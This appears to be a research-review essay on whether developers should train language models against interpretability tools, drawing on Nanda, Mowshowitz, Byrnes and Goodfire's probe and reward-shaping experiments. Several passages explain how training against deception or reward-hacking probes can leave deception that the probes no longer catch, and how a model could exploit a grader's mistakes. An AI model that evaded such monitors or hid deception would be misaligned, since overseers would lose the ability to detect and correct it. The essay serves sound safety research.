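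A made-up example shows how both can happen. Of 100 answers, 50 are honest, 45 are deceptive and flagged by a probe, and 5 are deceptive but missed. Suppose training stops the model from giving flagged answers and leaves the other two kinds in the same proportion. Deceptive answers then fall from 50% of the total to about 9% (5 of every 55), but the share of them that the probe catches falls from 90% to zero, so a developer who looks only at the probe will think the model never deceives.

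The second text is a 2025 post by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique". His rule is to train a model only on its output, not on what people learn by analyzing how it produced that output, because that analysis is how they discover that a model is misbehaving.

This is an argument for keeping interpretability as a held-out metric. If the developer in the example had held out a second probe with the same accuracy and independent errors, it would have caught about eight of the nine remaining deceptive answers, or fewer if the two probes tended to make the same mistakes. A commenter on Nanda's post says developers need a detector further back in the process than whatever they train on. Developers who train on answers can still check the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) and the activations behind it. Once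 they train on the activations, they have nothing further back to check.

A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* compares the two uses of a tool with a simple model. Suppose each training run produces an aligned model with probability pₐ, a misaligned model that the tool catches with probability p_c, and a misaligned model that it misses with probability pᵤ. A developer who uses the tool only as a test, and starts again whenever it catches something, ends up with a misaligned model with probability

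pᵤ / (1 − p_c)

If the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. Using the tool in training is better only if it leaves less than a 14% chance of a misaligned model. If training merely turned every catchable model into one the tool misses, the chance would be 40%. The post's author objects that a real model isn't wholly aligned or wholly misaligned, and what matters is how much training changes each of its tendencies.

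The objection leaves room for exceptions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's edition of *AGI ruin* includes Yudkowsky's caveat that he doesn't claim any of the difficulties is impossible to solve with enough time and unlimited retries. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a compromise in which a company could train on interpretability if it ran its safety evaluations on the version of the model from before that training and made that version as widely available as the new one. The tools would still work on the earlier version, but evaluating it would not reveal problems that first arise in the later training.

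Another suggestion is to save this kind of training for the end. A held-out tool becomes less useful as a test as developers keep revising their models in response to it, so they eventually lose little by training on it. Developers can also respond to a reading without putting it in the reward. If the reading from a probe for reward hacking starts to rise, they can stop the run, find and fix the tasks the model learned to cheat on, and restart from an earlier point. The model then gets no direct reward for a low reading, though the developers still won't notice any cheating that the probe misses.

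### Behaviour is a proxy too

Nanda replies that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour. Developers reward answers that people or other models approve of, and a model can produce such answers for bad reasons. He sees no fundamental reason why training on behaviour should be acceptable and training on internals forbidden. Which does more damage is an empirical question.

Developers might also be able to use readings of a model's internals to specify goals that are hard to specify through behaviour. For example, a developer may want a model to do the right thing for the right reason, and not only because it has noticed that someone is testing it. Two models can give identical answers for different reasons, and a reward based only on the answers would be the same for both.

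Nanda also questions how much there is to lose. In February 2026 he knew of no lie detector he trusted. Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, and he considered those uses experimental and thought no important decision depended on them. He hopes interpretability will become good enough to audit models, but doesn't think researchers should take that for granted. He also doesn't expect all tools to fail together. If a simple probe stops working, a more flexible one or an activation oracle may still work.

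In reply to Nanda, one commenter expects laboratories to use any technique that seems to solve a problem such as reward hacking unless someone has already shown that it damages the detectors, which would put the burden of proof on the technique's opponents. Nanda answers that outsiders could easily test for such damage, and that finding out how dangerous these techniques are is a high priority. But he would also want evidence that the damaged tools were useful for something important.

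Nanda describes a current convention in which developers train on behaviour, avoid training on the chain of thought, and don't bother with the internals. He would be surprised if frontier developers began to use internals soon, because their training software is highly optimised and hard to change. A commenter disagrees, estimating that adding a probe would take a few days. Nanda also points out that a common component of training, the reward model, is already much like a probe. It is a language model that scores answers, often by applying a simple linear formula to its own last layer. Developers have trained against such scores for years without any obvious harm to interpretability. However, a reward model normally reads its own activations while it processes the other model's text, so this precedent is only weak evidence about what happens when developers use the activations of the model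 being trained.

Nanda is most optimistic about methods that influence which of several lessons a model draws from its data. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which he and colleagues introduced in 2025, is of this kind. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. The new method removes the directions of unwanted concepts while the model trains. If a is an activation and v a direction of length 1, the model continues with

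a′ = a − (v · a) · v

For a = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), which removes the concept stored along v and leaves everything else unchanged. Researchers hope the model will then learn the intended lesson because the unintended one is harder to use.

Training tends to take the easiest route. An intervention must be very robust if the model can only do well on a task by undoing it. If the model can also do well in an acceptable way, the intervention only has to be harder to undo than the acceptable way is to learn. Nanda himself summarizes the 2025 results by saying that this "seems to somewhat work".

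### Separating beliefs from desires

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about ordinary language models. He thinks using interpretability in their training in any straightforward way is almost certainly a very bad idea, unless the tools become good enough to detect every problematic thought. But he argues that the human brain does something similar and avoids the most obvious failure. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. He infers that the brain's innate reward system responds to something inside the brain's learned model of the world.

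He explains this by a separation between beliefs and desires, which he says different parts of the brain store and update. In his deliberately simple version, the desires are a set of weights w that assign a value to any plan:

value = w · b

where b describes the plan and its expected results in terms of the person's beliefs. Errors in prediction change the beliefs. Rewards change the weights w. If someone believes that a plan will hurt a friend, the reward system can lower the value of that plan, but it can't directly change the belief to make the bad feeling stop. The reading therefore doesn't create a gradient that undermines its own accuracy.

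In a language model, one training signal changes all the parameters, including those that produce the activations a probe reads. A commenter suggests sending the signal from an interpretability tool only to the parameters responsible for desires. The commenter adds that such parameters may not exist, and that it isn't clear how to create them without making the model less capable.

Byrnes weakened his claim in a correction dated 13 February 2026. If the system already has two deceptive plans and only one sets off the alarm, the reward won't create the other plan, but the system will learn to repeat that plan if it happens to try it. The system may also approach such a plan in small steps, each slightly better rewarded than the last. Byrnes still considers the arrangement much less obviously doomed than the usual one, though he accepts that it may not be viable and notes that human compassion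 often fails in practice. He argues by analogy with the brain and reports no experiment on an artificial system.

### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, wants to use them to steer training as it happens. It has a commercial interest in the dispute because it raises money from investors and could sell a method that works. It announced its Series B funding round on 5 February 2026. Some commenters on Nanda's post suspect that Goodfire plans to sell such methods to frontier developers, but Nanda doubts that this is its main plan.

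Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* starts from the observation that a piece of training data teaches many things at once. If a text does arithmetic in the voice of a pirate, a model that trains on it gets better at arithmetic and also talks more like a pirate. To separate the lessons, Goodfire calculates for each SAE feature

average over tokens of zᵢ · (vᵢ · g)

where zᵢ is how active feature i is, vᵢ is its direction, and g is the gradient with respect to the activations. The result estimates how strongly a training step involves that feature. A developer could then keep the lesson about arithmetic and discard the one about pirates.

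Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work for long, because training bypasses the deletion. Goodfire therefore follows a principle it calls "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that calculates gradients), and cites concept ablation fine-tuning as one of its inspirations. Goodfire says some of its methods have kept working through a lot of training.

Goodfire responds to the held-out argument by proposing one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as SAEs, because they run at every step. A developer tests a finished model only once, so it can use slower tools, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate the model at length. Goodfire concedes that all such solutions are "currently hypothetical" and would need extensive testing before anyone used them in a frontier training run.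 It also accepts that tools built on the same assumptions about how networks store information may fail together.

The essay also claims that intentional design offers a better way to measure interpretability tools, by whether they can make training produce the desired result. Like other tests that measure success at a further task, this ends the regress of metrics only for that result.

### A reward for correcting mistakes

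Goodfire's main experiment so far uses probes to reduce hallucinations, meaning false claims that a model presents as fact. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT on questions that call for long factual answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes an answer. One probe finds the factual claims in it, and a second estimates the probability that each claim is false.
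2. When that probability is high, the system asks the model whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and the model writes a short response.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The system multiplies this score by two ratings from the original model, for how readable the response is and whether it stays on topic.
4. Reinforcement learning uses the product as the reward.

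The probes learned from labels produced by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had judged every response.

Training accounts for only part of the headline 58% reduction in hallucinations. The trained model made 10% fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which led to fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. The last 13 points came from the corrections themselves. To get the full 58%, the system also had to write 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and use the probes to pick the best. With the same monitoring and its own inserted corrections, the original model already hallucinated roughly 31% less.

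The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it didn't improve by saying less. Scores on most standard tests hardly changed, but the score on a general knowledge test fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

During training, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. Afterwards they ran the same probes on the trained model's own activations, and the probes picked out good corrections as well as they had before. This is encouraging, but they checked it in only one training run, and they say more training might change the result.

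The frozen copy also makes the experiment a weaker test of what critics fear. The trained model could raise its reward only through the text it wrote, because its own activations played no part in the score. In effect, the probes and the frozen copy were a reward model that needed little compute. The experiment supports using probes this way, but it doesn't show that training a model on readings of its own activations is safe.

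Prasad and colleagues measured hallucinations with largely the same Gemini procedure that had produced the probes' labels. They checked many of Gemini's judgements by hand, which matters because a model trained to score well on the probes could also learn to exploit Gemini's mistakes. Success with hallucinations may not carry over to a probe for deception, because researchers can look up a factual claim but have no comparable source to confirm whether a model was trying to deceive.

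### Editing what preference data teaches

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, studied the stage in which developers shape a language model's behaviour after its initial training. It used Dolci, a public data set which contains pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. Training on such pairs makes the model more likely to write answers like the preferred ones.

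They first looked for SAE features that were more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and grouped related features. These differences predicted which groups of features would become more common in the model's own answers, accounting for about 90% of the variation across groups. Predictions about how the model would respond to particular kinds of question were less accurate, at 58%. The analysis also suggested that the data would teach models to comply with unsafe requests, and tests before and after training confirmed this.

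To block an unwanted lesson, Bhalla and colleagues can change the reward. In theory, training with a reward r and a penalty for moving too far from the original model gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

where β sets the strength of that penalty. Reward shaping replaces r by r − λ · s, where s measures how strongly the answer expresses the unwanted concept. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and β is 1. One has a reward of 2.0 and an emoji score of 1.5. The other has a reward of 1.8 and an emoji score of 0.2. Ordinary training gives the first answer a probability of 55%. With λ = 0.5 the rewards become 1.25 and 1.7, and its probability falls to 39%.

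They compared this with removing the offending data, steering the activations during training, and adding a prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, so that the model doesn't have to learn it as a general habit. In a first test, they rewrote 5% of the training data to teach traits such as overconfidence or a tendency to mention goblins. All four methods could reduce the traits substantially, though removing individual words from training worked less well for traits that appear throughout an answer.

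The results on the real data were more mixed. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Efforts to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, often reduced tables and emojis too. The best method reliably reduced only one of four narrower habits that the analysis had found, which was inventing web links for sensitive topics. Increasing λ lowered flattery to about the model's earlier level, but further increases mainly made the model less accurate.

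Bhalla and colleagues attribute these failures to their formula's assumption that the reward is a sum of separate concepts. Concepts overlap, so a penalty on one also affects others. These experiments show that developers can use internals to change specific behaviours, with side effects. They don't settle the main dispute, because people or other models could recognise most of the behaviours in the answers.

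### Refitting the probe

A probe fitted to the original model may become less accurate as training changes that model. The developer can fit a new probe to the current activations, but then has to check the new probe each time, which is the regress of metrics in practice.

Nanda worries more about refitting a probe during training than about training against a fixed one. If the probe is fixed, he expects that developers can probably fit another one afterwards. If they refit it every 100 steps during training, he expects this to put pressure on the ability to probe the model at all. He acknowledges that refitting would probably also make the technique more effective, so developers have a reason to do it.

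A commenter finds this inconsistent. Adding a probe to the loss can have three outcomes:

- The model improves as intended and the probe still works.
- The probe stops working, but a new one fitted to the changed model works.
- The probe stops working, and so does any replacement of the same kind.

Nanda is willing to risk the third outcome once. The commenter argues that if the second outcome then occurs, this suggests at most that it will occur again. The next round would therefore be roughly the same gamble, and someone who accepted the first should accept the next. Nanda replies that many rounds put far more pressure on the model than one.

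Even if the commenter is right about each round, the risk adds up over many rounds. A run of 5,000 steps with a refit every 100 steps has 50 rounds. If each round had an independent 2% chance of making the model impossible to probe, the chance of this happening at least once would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The 2% is invented, and the true figure could be much smaller or change during training. The commenter also proposes a different method, which recalculates the probe continuously and accounts for the recalculation in the gradient. Neither side reports an experiment on repeated refitting.

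The nearest measurement, from Bhalla and colleagues, concerns steering instead of probes. They trained models to refuse harmful requests while adding a "refusal" direction to the activations. Afterwards, adding that direction had less effect on the models' behaviour than before. A direction recalculated from the trained model was also weaker than normal, though by less, so refitting the tool once recovered only part of the lost effect. When they steered on the rejected answers instead of the preferred ones, the direction remained more usable.
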